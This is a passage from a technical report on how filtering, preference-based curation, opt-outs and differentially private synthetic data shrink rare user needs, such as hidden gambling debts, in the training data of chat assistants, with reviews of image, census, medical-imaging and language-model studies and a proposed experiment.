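Qiao and colleagues also worked out how fast the variance falls. In one dimension, with large samples, their calculation comes down to

*V_t* ≈ *V*_(*t*−1) (1 − *ψ*/(*t* + 1)), with *ψ* = 1 − (*b* + *a*²)

Here *V_t* is the variance of the pool after *t* rounds, *b* is the variance of the kept points as a fraction of the variance of all the candidates, and *a* is the distance between the two groups' means in standard deviations. Multiplying these factors together gives a variance that shrinks roughly in proportion to *t*^(−*ψ*), a power law, so it falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

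If the target is already at the mean and the filter keeps the nearest quarter of the candidates, *ψ* is about 0.97, and about 10% of the variance remains after ten rounds. If the filter discards only the farthest tenth, *ψ* is about 0.38, and about 45% remains. Even a mild filter therefore removes much of the variance if it cuts the same tail every round, although filtering once removes far less.

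The simulations agree with the theory. In one set, with ten dimensions and 300 rounds, a filter kept only the top 5% of points. Drawing more points per round slowed the loss of variance when new data replaced old data without the filter, but made almost no difference with it.

They also tried non-normal distributions. After 200 rounds of accumulation without a filter, the spread of the data was between 95% and 104% of its original value. With a filter, it was below 15% in every case, and below 2% for a distribution with heavy tails. In a distribution with several peaks of unequal size, the smallest peak held 21% to 28% of the data without a filter and 16% to 17% with one. The smallest group shrank but did not disappear, though it started out far larger than any rare need.

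### Filters on images and news

The image experiments show more clearly when a filter helps. Qiao and colleagues trained image generators on three standard collections: CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), STL-10 (similar subjects) and CelebA (faces). They divided the real images, which served as references, very unevenly among ten parties. In each round, a filter kept 50,000 of 200,000 generated images and added them to a pool that excluded the original training images. The next generator trained on 50,000 images from this pool.

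The table gives recall after ten rounds. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, so a low value means the generator has lost some of the variety in the real images.

| Filter | Compares each image with | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| K-means | Other generated images | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
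| CenterMatch | The average of the local real images | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| CovMatch | The variation in the local real images | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Shared reference, one for all parties | The combined reference | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Shared reference, one per party | Every party's reference | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Choosing images at random preserved more variety than any of the ordinary filters on CIFAR-10, but all of those filters beat random choice by a wide margin on the faces. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces have so much in common that even a skewed selection keeps their basic features.

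On STL-10, CenterMatch and CovMatch slightly improved recall but did worse than random choice on a standard measure of overall distance from the real images. When the researchers divided the real images evenly, so that each party's reference was representative, filtering reduced the damage. The main danger is therefore an unrepresentative reference, and how much harm it does depends on the data.

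In one small test on text, Qiao and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Llama 2 on news articles and summaries. A filter kept the generated text that shared the most words with reference articles on technology. The resulting models did worse on all other topics than models trained on a random selection, and the difference appeared in the early rounds. This is the closest of their experiments to an assistant, but they do not present it as a full benchmark of language models.

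### A reference that nobody holds alone

Qiao and colleagues propose the shared references in the table as the remedy. In the simpler version, a central server sends every party a rough guess at the overall distribution. Each party moves the guess part of the way towards its own data and returns the result. The server averages the results and sends out the average as the new guess, and the process repeats.

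The guess settles near the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared distance from all the parties' data. The filter then drops generated examples if removing them would bring the generated set closer to this barycentre.

The other version builds a separate stand-in for each party's data and lets every party score every example. Each additional example that suits the same party counts for less. This version had the higher recall on all three image collections, probably because averaging very different parties can blur what is distinctive about each.

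The parties never exchange their raw records, but this alone does not guarantee privacy, so the researchers suggest adding formal protection. They also warn that if most of the parties share a bias, the reference will have it too.

### Consenting users as a local reference

A developer that builds its filter from consenting users' conversations is in a similar position to one of these hospitals. Its reference data covers only part of the population, and the people outside it may differ in ways the developer cannot see. The developer also cannot combine its reference data with those people's conversations.

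However, consenting users probably make up most of an assistant's users and have a huge range of needs, so their conversations are much more varied than a reference made only of technology articles. The theory also assumes a single target, but a filter could instead keep any conversation that is close to at least one real conversation. It would then keep most generated conversations with gamblers, because they would be close to those of the 800 consenting gamblers. But if none of the 800 asked how to tell a spouse that the house is at risk, a generated conversation about that would still be far from every real one, and the filter could mistake it for an error.

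The warning applies here better than the remedy does, because a shared reference relies on each part of the population appearing in the data of some party that agrees to take part. Other AI companies also lack data from people who didn't consent, quite possibly many of the same people. A debt charity or a patients' group would be a more useful partner, provided the people it serves agreed.

### Selection by a single preference

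Reward models can cause a similar loss without any local reference data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts with image services such as Midjourney, which show a user four versions of a picture and enlarge the one the user picks. At least one public training set contains only pictures chosen this way, so the next generation of models may learn from users' favourites alone.

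In their model, a generator produces *K* samples, and a chooser picks sample *x* with a probability proportional to exp(*r*(*x*)), where *r* is the reward. The next generator trains only on the chosen samples. When *K* is very large, each round changes the distribution to

*p*_(*t*+1)(*x*) ∝ *p_t*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*))

After *t* rounds, filtering has therefore multiplied the original distribution by exp(*t* *r*(*x*)). Post-training with a reward gives the same formula with *β* = 1/*t*, so each round of filtering weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

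Suppose 1% of generated conversations involve a gambling debt, and their reward is 0.5 lower than the others'. In a direct comparison, the chooser would pick the gambling conversation 38% of the time. But the share of conversations about gambling debts falls to about 0.6% after one round, 0.08% after five and 0.007% after ten. Offering the chooser fewer candidates slows the change, because with *K* candidates, no type of conversation can become more than *K* times as common in one round.

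Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises to the highest level available at the start and that its variance vanishes. Only the part of the original distribution that earns this top reward remains, in its original proportions. A rare need therefore disappears only if conversations about it score below that level, perhaps because they are upsetting, oddly worded or hard to answer well.

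The image service also suggests a partial solution, since its users compare four pictures made from the same prompt. A developer could likewise compare conversations about gambling debts with one another, rather than with conversations about dinner recipes, and keep the best. The filter would then not change the mix of needs, though it could still favour the most typical conversations about gambling debts.

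Real data also limits the loss. Ferbach and colleagues show that if a fixed share of real data enters every round, the model stays within a bounded distance of the real distribution. In the gambling example, if half of each round's data is real and 1% of the real users have the debt, the share with the debt settles at about 0.7% instead of vanishing. In Qiao and colleagues' model, the variance still goes to zero because the share of real data keeps shrinking. The loss therefore depends on how much of each round's training data is real, and simply keeping the real data in storage does not help.

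Image experiments have shown the same drift. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a generator trained on curated CIFAR-10 images produced more and more airplanes, the class with the highest simulated preference. Mixing in real images brought the output closer to the real distribution.

### Selection by several preferences

Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that filtering by reward need not end with one kind of output. They change one step in Ferbach and colleagues' model. Before each choice, the developer randomly picks one of two reward functions, the first with probability *w* and the second with probability 1 − *w*. The two functions could represent two groups of users with different tastes.

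The result is a stable mixture of conversations that one group or the other rates highly. If each group's preference barely promotes the other group's favourites, the first group's favourites make up a share close to *w*. In an idealised case, this mixture is also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard game theory formula for a fair compromise between parties with unequal influence.

The proof needs several conditions:

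- The two groups' favourites do not overlap, and the generator produces some of both at the start.
- The chooser sees a very large number of candidates each time.
- Conversations that are nobody's favourite lose share in every round.
- Neither preference gives the other group's favourites much of a boost, an effect that Falahati and colleagues call leakage.

Let *κ*_1 be the most that the first preference can boost the second group's favourites relative to its own group's, and *κ*_2 the reverse. If the first group's share settles, it does so between

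(*w* − *κ*_1)/(1 − *κ*_1) and *w*/(1 − *κ*_2)

With *w* = 10% and both leakages at 5%, the range is about 5% to 11%. The lower limit is above zero only if *κ*_1 is smaller than *w*. A preference that governs 10% of the choices must therefore favour its own conversations over the others by more than ten to one, and one that governs 1% by more than a hundred to one. At lower ratios, the group's conversations might still survive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

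It is also harder to generate enough candidates for a rare group. If 1% of generated conversations suit the group and the chooser sees four at a time, about 96% of the sets contain no suitable conversation to choose.

The result protects groups whose preferences the developer has included, and Falahati and colleagues extend it to more than two preferences. But the third condition means that conversations no included preference favours shrink towards zero, so a filter with two preferences keeps two peaks and removes the rest of the tail. The difficulty with absent users is finding out what they prefer. A developer could guess or ask similar people, but it cannot learn absent users' preferences from the ratings of users who stayed.

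### Private copies of real chats

To protect users' privacy, a developer could train a generator on real chats, then train the assistant only on new chats the generator writes. The new chats are meant to show what people ask for without repeating anyone's words. An ordinary generator can't guarantee this, because it may memorise individual examples and reproduce them.

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them contains an additional person's record. A randomised method *A* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set *S* of possible outputs,

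P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*

A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. If *ε* is 0.5 and *δ* is zero, including a person's data can make any outcome at most 1.65 times as likely, because *e*^0.5 ≈ 1.65. For chats, the protected record should cover everything a person has written, since protecting each conversation separately gives less protection to someone who has had a hundred of them.

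To train a neural network with differential privacy, a developer can cap how much each record changes the model at each step and add random noise to the total. The same privacy guarantee then covers the generator's output and anything the developer does with it, including training an assistant. Thousands of recipe requests push the model in much the same direction, so their combined effect stands out from the noise, but the noise can easily hide the small, capped effect of a single unusual conversation.

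### Three users and three thousand

Counting how many users have a particular need shows how much privacy protection obscures rare needs. Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2024) explain in *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact* that the standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the scale of the noise is 1/*ε*.

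The standard deviation of the noise is √2/*ε*, or about 2.8 when *ε* is 0.5. It is the same size whether three people have the need or 3,000:

| Users with the need | Noise relative to the true count | Chance that the noisy count is zero or less | Chance that it reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 30 | 9% | under 0.001% | 99.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | effectively none | effectively certain |

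The last column matters because noise also adds false needs to the counts. If the developer checks a list of 10,000 possible needs that no user has, about 1,100 of them will get a noisy count of 3 or more. To avoid generating conversations for these, the developer might ignore any count below 20. That would remove nearly all the false needs, but also nearly every need that only three people have.

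The example assumes that each user counts towards one need. If a user could count towards five, the developer would have to add five times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee.

The problem follows from the definition of differential privacy, so a better method that meets the definition cannot avoid it. When *δ* is zero, removing three people one after another can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^(3*ε*), which is about 4.5 when *ε* is 0.5. This limit applies to the probability that a need appears anywhere in the generated data. If that probability is one in a million without those three people, it is at most about 4.5 in a million with them.

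For 3,000 people, the same bound is too loose to matter in practice. It is also very loose for three people if *ε* is 10, but the privacy guarantee is then much weaker. The generator can still produce needs it learned from public text without the three users' chats. The bound applies to needs that the developer could have learned about only from those chats, which are the ones the developer most needs a private copy for.

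### What private generators do to small groups

Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) reported the best-known early test of private generators on small groups in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*. They compared three generators on census records, hospital stays, shopping records and images of handwritten digits, training each generator ten times in every setting and drawing ten datasets from each trained version. They then measured each group's size in the generated data and how well a simple classifier trained on those data worked for that group.

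PrivBayes and PATE-GAN changed group sizes in opposite ways. PrivBayes adds noise to tables of counts and sets any negative results to zero, so its errors tend to push small counts up. This made small groups larger, which the researchers call a Robin Hood effect. PATE-GAN, in which several models vote on whether a record looks real, made small groups even smaller, a "Matthew" effect. When the researchers cut one sex to less than 10% of the census data, PATE-GAN generated hardly any records for that sex at nearly all privacy levels. The third generator, DP-WGAN, had mixed effects.

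Under all three generators, small groups usually lost more accuracy than large ones, or lost it less predictably, and stronger privacy increased the loss. This happened even with PrivBayes, which generated extra records for small groups. A private generator can therefore produce plenty of records for a small group that are still inaccurate, and a developer that only counted its generated gamblers would miss the errors.

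Rare examples can disappear even without privacy protection. With its privacy protection switched off, PATE-GAN still produced no images of the digit 8 when it was trained on a tenth of the usual number of them.

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, tried to separate these causes. They began with artificial data containing two groups, so they could control each group's size and how complicated the relationships within it were. The generators did worse for the smaller group, and simple generators did worse for the more complicated one. A group that was both smaller and more complicated usually fared worst. Differential privacy increased the smaller group's disadvantage and, with one generator, the more complicated group's as well.

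They then used nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, covering white and Black residents of five large states. There were about ten times as many white people as Black people. For each pair of characteristics, such as age and occupation, they measured how far the generated combinations were from the real ones on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the average errors for AIM, the generator that performed best overall:

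| Setup | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone, *ε* = 1 | 2.86 | 3.03 | 8.60 | 8.80 |
| One model for everyone, no privacy | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| Separate models, *ε* = 1 | 2.57 | 2.82 | 8.12 | 8.51 |
| Separate models, *ε* = 10 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 4.44 | 4.59 |
| Separate models, no privacy | 1.55 | 1.72 | 2.98 | 3.16 |

Even without privacy protection, the errors from a single model for everyone were about three or more times as high for Black people as for white people. Most of that gap must therefore have a cause other than privacy protection, probably that a single model mainly fits the largest group. The researchers adapted AIM themselves to run without privacy protection, so small differences between the results with and without it mean little.

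The harm from privacy protection is clearer in the separate models. Without protection, the error for Black men was about twice that for white men, and at *ε* = 1 it was more than three times as high. Black people made up roughly 45,000 of the records, so this harm affected a group thousands of times larger than one with a truly rare need.

Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend a separate model for each group for a similar reason. If each person belongs to only one group, the developer can run a private method on each group without weakening the overall privacy guarantee. In their tests on generated data, separate models reduced differences between groups with little loss of overall quality.

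Andrey and colleagues' results are less consistent. When they trained classifiers to predict income, separate AIM models helped Black women and men at *ε* = 10 but hurt both at *ε* = 1. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the loss from using generated data rose from 1.91 to 2.71 points for Black women and from 2.04 to 2.55 for Black men.

Separate models also require the developer to know who belongs to each group. This is realistic for a few large groups in a census, but under strong privacy protection, a separate model for three people with the same rare need would learn almost nothing. Both studies used tables of facts about people. Synthetic conversations made with privacy protection could behave differently because a language model starts with a great deal of public knowledge, but the limit on what it can learn from three people's chats is the same.

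### Copying a chat its author withheld

A private synthetic copy of consenting users' conversations is missing the same needs as the originals, and it also has added noise. To help fill in the needs of users who didn't consent, the developer would have to train the generator on conversations that those users had asked it not to use.

Whether that respects their refusal depends partly on why they refused. Some people fear that a model will repeat something they wrote, and a strong privacy guarantee largely addresses that fear. Others don't want a company to profit from their conversations or use them to build its products, and the guarantee doesn't address that objection. A person who turns off OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" switch has refused to let their conversations improve the model, which is the purpose of the synthetic copy even if it hides their identity.

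A developer could ask about this use separately and let users choose between full training, training only through a private copy, and neither. Some people who now refuse might accept the private copy, but the surveys of chatbot users described earlier did not test such an offer. The developer would also have to tell users that, with a strong privacy guarantee, the process can pass on almost nothing about a need that is nearly unique to one person.

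## What the trained assistant loses

In the example of the 100,000 users, 2% of real users have hidden gambling debts, but opt-outs and a sharpening generator reduce their share of the training data to 0.8%. How much worse the assistant serves these users depends on whether it gives everyone the same kind of answer or adapts to hints in the conversation.

### One answer for everyone

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the model directly on conversations with good replies. A reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of replies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual way of turning these choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model:

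P(rater prefers *A* to *B*) = *σ*(*r*(*x*, *A*) − *r*(*x*, *B*)), with *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*))

Here *x* is the conversation so far and *r* is a reply's score. The developer finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices.

Suppose many users send the same vague request for help with money. Reply *A* is a budget plan, and reply *B* first asks whether gambling is part of the problem. Only the gamblers prefer *B*, and the raters have the same preferences as the users in the data. If 2% prefer *B*, the best-fitting scores put *A* ahead by log(98/2), or about 3.9. If 0.8% do, the lead grows to about 4.8. An assistant that always gives the higher-scoring reply writes the budget plan in both cases, so the missing gamblers don't change its reply.

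With more than two possible replies, the standard method ranks them as a Borda count would, by how often people prefer each one to the alternatives, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). A group of 2% seldom changes that order either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the method to a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people's interests against each other whose weights nobody openly chose. It adds that direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

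A small group can still decide the majority preference when everyone else is almost evenly split. If 50.5% of the other users prefer *A* and all the gamblers prefer *B*, *B* wins narrowly when gamblers make up 2% of the data, but *A* wins when they make up 0.8%.

### Learning what a cue means

A reward model scores each reply in the context of its conversation, so it can learn to give high scores to different replies for different people. It needs training examples that connect a cue in the conversation with what the person wants.

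Suppose a tenth of the 2,000 gamblers send only "can they take my house", and so do 300 of the other 98,000 users, perhaps because of a divorce or a lost job. Of these 500 people, 200 (40%) are hiding a gambling debt. Among the consenting users who send the message, about 80 of 322 (25%) are. Adding synthetic conversations that perfectly copy those of consenting users keeps the share at 25%.

That difference can change the best reply. If a gentle question about gambling helps a gambler twice as much as it annoys anyone else, it is worth asking whenever more than a third of the people who send the message are gamblers. An assistant trained on everyone's conversations would ask, while one trained only on the consenting users' conversations would not. When everyone got a single answer, losing the gamblers' conversations made little difference to them, because at 2% they were already too few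 to change it. But they are a large minority of the people who send this message, so here the loss deprives them of a reply they would otherwise have got.

The assistant loses more when a cue comes only from users missing from the training data, because the data then has no examples linking that cue to a need. Synthetic conversations may not provide those examples either, since simulated users tend to explain everything at once instead of hinting.

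A reward model also can't easily detect from anonymous comparisons that the gamblers exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters differ, choices between pairs of replies do not reveal which types of rater exist. If 30% of raters prefer *B* to *A*, and 30% of a different set of raters prefer *C* to *A*, the two results could reflect one group that dislikes *A* or two groups with separate tastes. Identifying the types requires raters to rank at least three replies.

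These losses are inferred from how the training works. No study appears to have removed a group's conversations and tested whether a chatbot stopped recognizing that group's cues. A large pretrained model may already have learned from debt forums what a worried question about a house can mean, which would make the loss of understanding smaller by an unknown amount.

### From biased data to biased behaviour

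A related question is whether skewed generated data make a model treat groups differently. In an early study, *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators and classifiers in which each model learned from its predecessor's output. In one experiment on photographs of faces, accuracy dropped by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data.

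Wyllie and colleagues also describe disparity amplification, in which people whom a system serves badly stop using it, so the next model has even less data about them. Something similar could worsen the effects of the consent gap, since a gambler who gets three useless budget plans has little reason to ask again.

The most direct evidence on language models comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to generate training examples, mixed these with real data, and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. Generated examples made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the total. They deliberately introduced gender or cultural bias with six kinds of prompt, for instance by asking for a biography of the "outstanding" one of two colleagues. For gender, a seventh,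 neutral prompt asked for a biography of someone in a given profession.

The researchers tested the models on ten tasks. In one, a model read a real biography and named the person's profession. Adding generated biographies to the training data raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women, regardless of the type of bias or the share of generated data. In another task, the salaries the models recommended rose for both sexes, but generally more for men.

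More examples of women did not prevent this. When the prompt was neutral, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most professions, including professor and software engineer. Yet in a task where the model chose whom to hire, the neutral prompt produced the largest disparities. A developer could therefore generate plenty of conversations with gamblers and still produce an assistant that serves them worse.

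The results for culture were more mixed. On tasks such as spotting spam or hate speech, a 10% or 20% share of generated data generally improved performance for all four cultures tested (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish), and for Spanish even 50% helped. On tasks that involved recognising prejudice or insults, even small shares reduced performance, and larger shares reduced it further. Generated data can therefore improve a general skill while damaging a closely related one that depends on understanding a particular group.

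Li and colleagues then repeated the training over several rounds, each with equal amounts of fresh real data and generated data. Accuracy eventually fell for men as well as women, and the gap in recommended salaries widened. They tried three remedies, which each helped in some cases but not in all: adding a warning that a text may be biased, masking words that identify a group, and pulling the generated data closer to the real data during training.

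The direction of the effect depends on the model. In a larger test with GPT-4o-mini, replacing half of nearly 90,000 real biographies with generated ones raised women's recommended salaries and lowered men's. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's training for fairness had already made the model favour women in these tasks. Their experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, and most of the bias was deliberate. They therefore show that a skew in generated data can change how a model behaves, but not how large the effect would be in an ordinary chatbot.

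### When generated images help

Medical imaging provides the best evidence that generated data can improve a model for underrepresented groups. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on tissue samples, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They generated extra images with the groups evenly represented, then trained diagnostic models on both real and generated images.

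Performance improved in all three fields. On chest X-rays from a separate collection, the average score rose by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. In one test on skin conditions, the researchers kept no more than 100 real training images from the less common sex. With generated images, the model became 63.5% better at catching high-risk conditions in a separate set of Australian photographs, and the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller.

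The skin generator had an advantage, however, because it had also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian population and from the study's third population, in Colombia, so the information it added was partly about the people in the test. The X-ray generator had not trained on any images from the separate collection but still helped, perhaps because more varied images made the diagnostic model rely less on accidental features of its training set.

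*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), a study of chest scans, shows that much depends on how a developer uses the generated data. The researchers generated 40,000 images, divided evenly between the sexes, five age groups, and patients with and without COVID-19. They trained classifiers to detect the disease and tested them on ten subgroups defined by sex and age. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

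| Training data | Average of subgroups | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real images | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| A more balanced selection of the real images | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| All real images mixed with 40,000 generated | 0.852 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 real images mixed with 40,000 generated | 0.852 | 0.31 |
| 500 real images mixed with 40,000 generated | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| 40,000 generated images first, then 585 real | 0.805 | 0.524 |

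When real images were plentiful, adding generated ones nearly doubled the worst subgroup's score. With only 500 real images, the mixture did worse than the full real dataset. The researchers call this harm and attribute it to flaws in the generated images outweighing the signal from the real ones. But none of the 22 training set-ups they list uses 500 real images alone, so the comparison doesn't show that those 500 would have worked better without the generated ones.

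The order of training made a larger difference. When the model trained on the generated images first and then on 585 real ones, the worst subgroup scored more than three times as high as when the model trained on a similar mixture all at once. In these experiments, generated images that represented every group equally also worked much better than images that copied the real proportions of ages and sexes. Models that trained first on images with the real proportions never matched the model trained on real data alone, however many real images followed.

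The result with 585 images also depended on the 62,829 real images, from 644 other patients, used to train the generator. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe those 62,829 images as their held-out set, so the generator may have trained on some of the test images. That would inflate the results of every model trained on generated images, but it would not explain why the balanced images worked better than the matched ones, since the same generator produced both.

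### How far conversations resemble scans

Some of the conditions that helped in these studies also hold for a developer with a consent gap. The developer has plenty of real conversations, and its generator has learned from much broader data than those conversations. The developer can also train on generated conversations first and real ones afterwards, although nobody seems to have tested whether the order matters as much for an assistant.

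The differences are more serious. A hospital records each patient's age and sex, so researchers know which groups are short of images and can generate more. A developer has no such record of the needs missing from its conversations. Even the smallest groups in the imaging studies had some real images, and the generators learned what those groups look like from these images. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may be unable to produce images of some groups, or may produce only one typical version of them. They do not think generated images should replace efforts to collect real ones.

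With a scan, the patient also either has COVID-19 or doesn't, so researchers can check a generated image's label against real diagnoses. If a simulated gambler thanks the assistant for a reply that a real gambler would find humiliating, there is no test result to reveal the mistake, and the assistant may learn to give that reply.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models adjusted to perform equally well for different groups in one setting did not stay fair on data from elsewhere. By analogy, an assistant that serves every group of consenting users equally well could still serve absent users badly.

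### Why the average score can look fine

The chest scans also show how an average can hide a failure. Classifiers trained on real data alone were 99.6% accurate on a test set of 16,761 images, but their score on the worst subgroup was close to chance. Few patients belong to that subgroup, so errors on it hardly affect the overall accuracy.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, saw accuracy and fairness move in opposite directions in a language model. They trained a small model (half a billion parameters) on 27,752 real biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. In one experiment, the model wrote a new set of biographies after seeing three real examples for each profession. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on that set, had it write the next set, and continued this way for five rounds. After each round, they tested the current model on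 real biographies by asking it to choose between the person's profession and one alternative.

Overall accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.8%, but the typical difference in accuracy between men and women in the same profession grew from 13.2 to 18.9 percentage points. For attorneys, where the alternative was paralegal, men's advantage rose from about 20 points to 41 after one round and almost 50 after five. Figures for single professions fluctuated a lot, so the overall gap is more reliable.

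As a control, the researchers kept training a model on the real biographies. Its gap stayed between 11 and 13 points, but its accuracy ended at only 74.3%, so a developer who chose between the two final models on accuracy would pick the less fair one.

The language models' perplexity also improved, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on the text each model had just trained on, so a low score mostly means that the generated biographies were easy to predict. An example in their appendix suggests what the more predictable text leaves out. A real dietitian's biography says that she doesn't believe in diets and wants to raise her four children as "foodies". By the fifth round, the model continued the same opening by describing a specialist in weight management programmes.

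The test was about gender and professions, which are not rare, and other experiments in the study gave less clear-cut results. When the model instead kept training on its own few-shot output without restarting, its gap widened for two rounds, then narrowed again as overall accuracy fell to 71.7%. But in repeated training, an average hides a loss even more easily when the need is rare. If an assistant's success rate with the gamblers falls from 80% to 50%, its average over all users falls by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

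Even that assumes the benchmark contains the right share of gamblers. A test set drawn from consenting users has half that share, and a standard test of school and university subjects has none. Benchmark questions also tend to state the problem clearly, so they don't test whether an assistant picks up a hint. If the developer uses its reward model to grade the replies, the grades reflect the preferences of the people who supplied its comparisons, and a reply that ignores a hint may get full marks.

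### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that withheld a group's chatbot conversations, replaced them with generated ones and then tested the assistant on that group. The closest design is in the skin study by Ktena and colleagues, who removed one sex's images, generated replacements and measured the effect on both sexes. Li and colleagues worked with language models, but they started with complete real data and added bias to it.

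Researchers could run this experiment without using anyone's conversations against their wishes, by recruiting volunteers who agree to every part of the study and say privately which needs they have. They would then treat some volunteers as if they had opted out. In one version these volunteers would be chosen at random, and in another they would be drawn much more often from people with a particular need, as with the gamblers. Comparing the two versions would show how much harm comes from having less data and how much comes from losing a certain kind of person.

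The researchers would train copies of the same model on several datasets:

- all the volunteers' conversations
- only the conversations of those who had not "opted out"
- those conversations plus output from a generator that learned from them alone
- those conversations plus output from a pretrained generator with no instructions about the missing need
- those conversations plus output from the same pretrained generator, told to simulate people with that need

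Each filled dataset should be as large as the complete one. Another dataset, brought to the same size by repeating real conversations, would show whether generated text has any effect that repetition doesn't. The researchers would run supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling several times each, because results for small groups can vary by chance between runs.

The volunteers whose conversations had been withheld would then use the finished assistants and rate the replies without knowing which assistant wrote them. In some conversations they should state the need openly, and in others only hint at it as a person naturally would. If the assistants do equally well when the need is stated but not when it is hinted at, the assistant trained without the withheld conversations has mainly lost the ability to pick up on hints.

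For each kind of conversation, the result could be a single number:

recovery = (*S*_filled − *S*_gap) / (*S*_full − *S*_gap)

Here *S* is the withheld group's average rating for an assistant trained on the filled data, the data with the gap, or the full data. A recovery of 1 means the generated conversations made up for the missing ones, 0 means they didn't change the rating, and a negative number means they lowered it. If training on the full data gives no higher rating than training on the data with the gap, pretraining probably already covered the need well enough, so there was little to recover.

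The conversations would have to be new, because a generator trained on a public collection such as WildChat, as UserLM-8b was, might have memorized the conversations the researchers withheld. The volunteers would also differ from real absent users because they are willing to share their conversations. The experiment could therefore measure how well a known need survives the pipeline, but not how many of the users who actually opted out have that need.

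## Generating unusual users on purpose

One of the assistants in that experiment would train on conversations from a generator told to simulate people with the missing need. Developers can give that instruction only for needs they can name, so researchers have looked for ways to make generators produce unusual users without a list of needs. Whether these methods can recover a need depends on why it is missing from the generated conversations.

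A model may have learned about a rare need but seldom include it in the conversations it writes. If the need appears in one of every 100,000 conversations, a batch of 20,000 will probably miss it, but a method that made it a hundred times more likely would yield about twenty examples. The model may also have learned nothing about the need, because nobody wrote about it where a web crawler could find it. In that case, new prompts and sampling settings can't supply it, although the model may sometimes arrive at it by combining things it learned separately.

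### Personas from population statistics

The most common method is to give the generator a persona. To get a realistic mix of people, a developer can draw the personas' ages, sexes and jobs from census tables. This corrects one part of the problem. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of the population with recorded traits *x*, and *q*(need | *x*) the chance that the generator gives a persona with those traits a particular need. The need's share of the generated conversations is

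*Q*(need) = Σ_*x* *P*(*x*) *q*(need | *x*)

The census supplies *P*(*x*), but *q* still comes from the generator. If a sharpening generator gives a hidden gambling debt to 0.01% of personas in every age group, 0.01% of all personas will have one, whatever the mix of ages. Census personas also can't correct for people who opt out because of the need itself.

A generator can create more kinds of users when it has a longer list of traits to draw from. *DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to extract personal traits from about 64,000 samples of chatbot dialogue. Merging and filtering them produced a tree of 8,496 traits, in which one branch runs from lifestyle to food preference to vegan.

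To build a person, their software draws age, gender, job and location from fixed tables, because a model favours majority groups when it chooses these itself. The model then invents the person's values and a few life stories. Finally, the software ranks traits from the tree by their similarity to the person's core traits and adds some of them. It draws 50% of these from the nearest third, 30% from the middle third and 20% from the farthest third, which supplies traits one would not expect of such a person.

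GPT-4o, acting as judge, counted an average of 50.9 traits per persona, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier method, and rated the new personas' uniqueness at 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.86. When the personas answered questions from the World Values Survey, the gap between simulated and real answers shrank by 31.7%.

This method can produce some needs that nobody wrote about, because it combines traits that rarely occur together. A language model is familiar with both kidney failure and religious fasts, and a persona with both might ask for recipes that suit both. But if the software picked 50 of the 8,496 traits entirely at random, any two particular traits would appear together in only about one persona in 29,000. The tree also contains only traits that came up in dialogues the researchers could obtain, and they removed traits they considered too specific.

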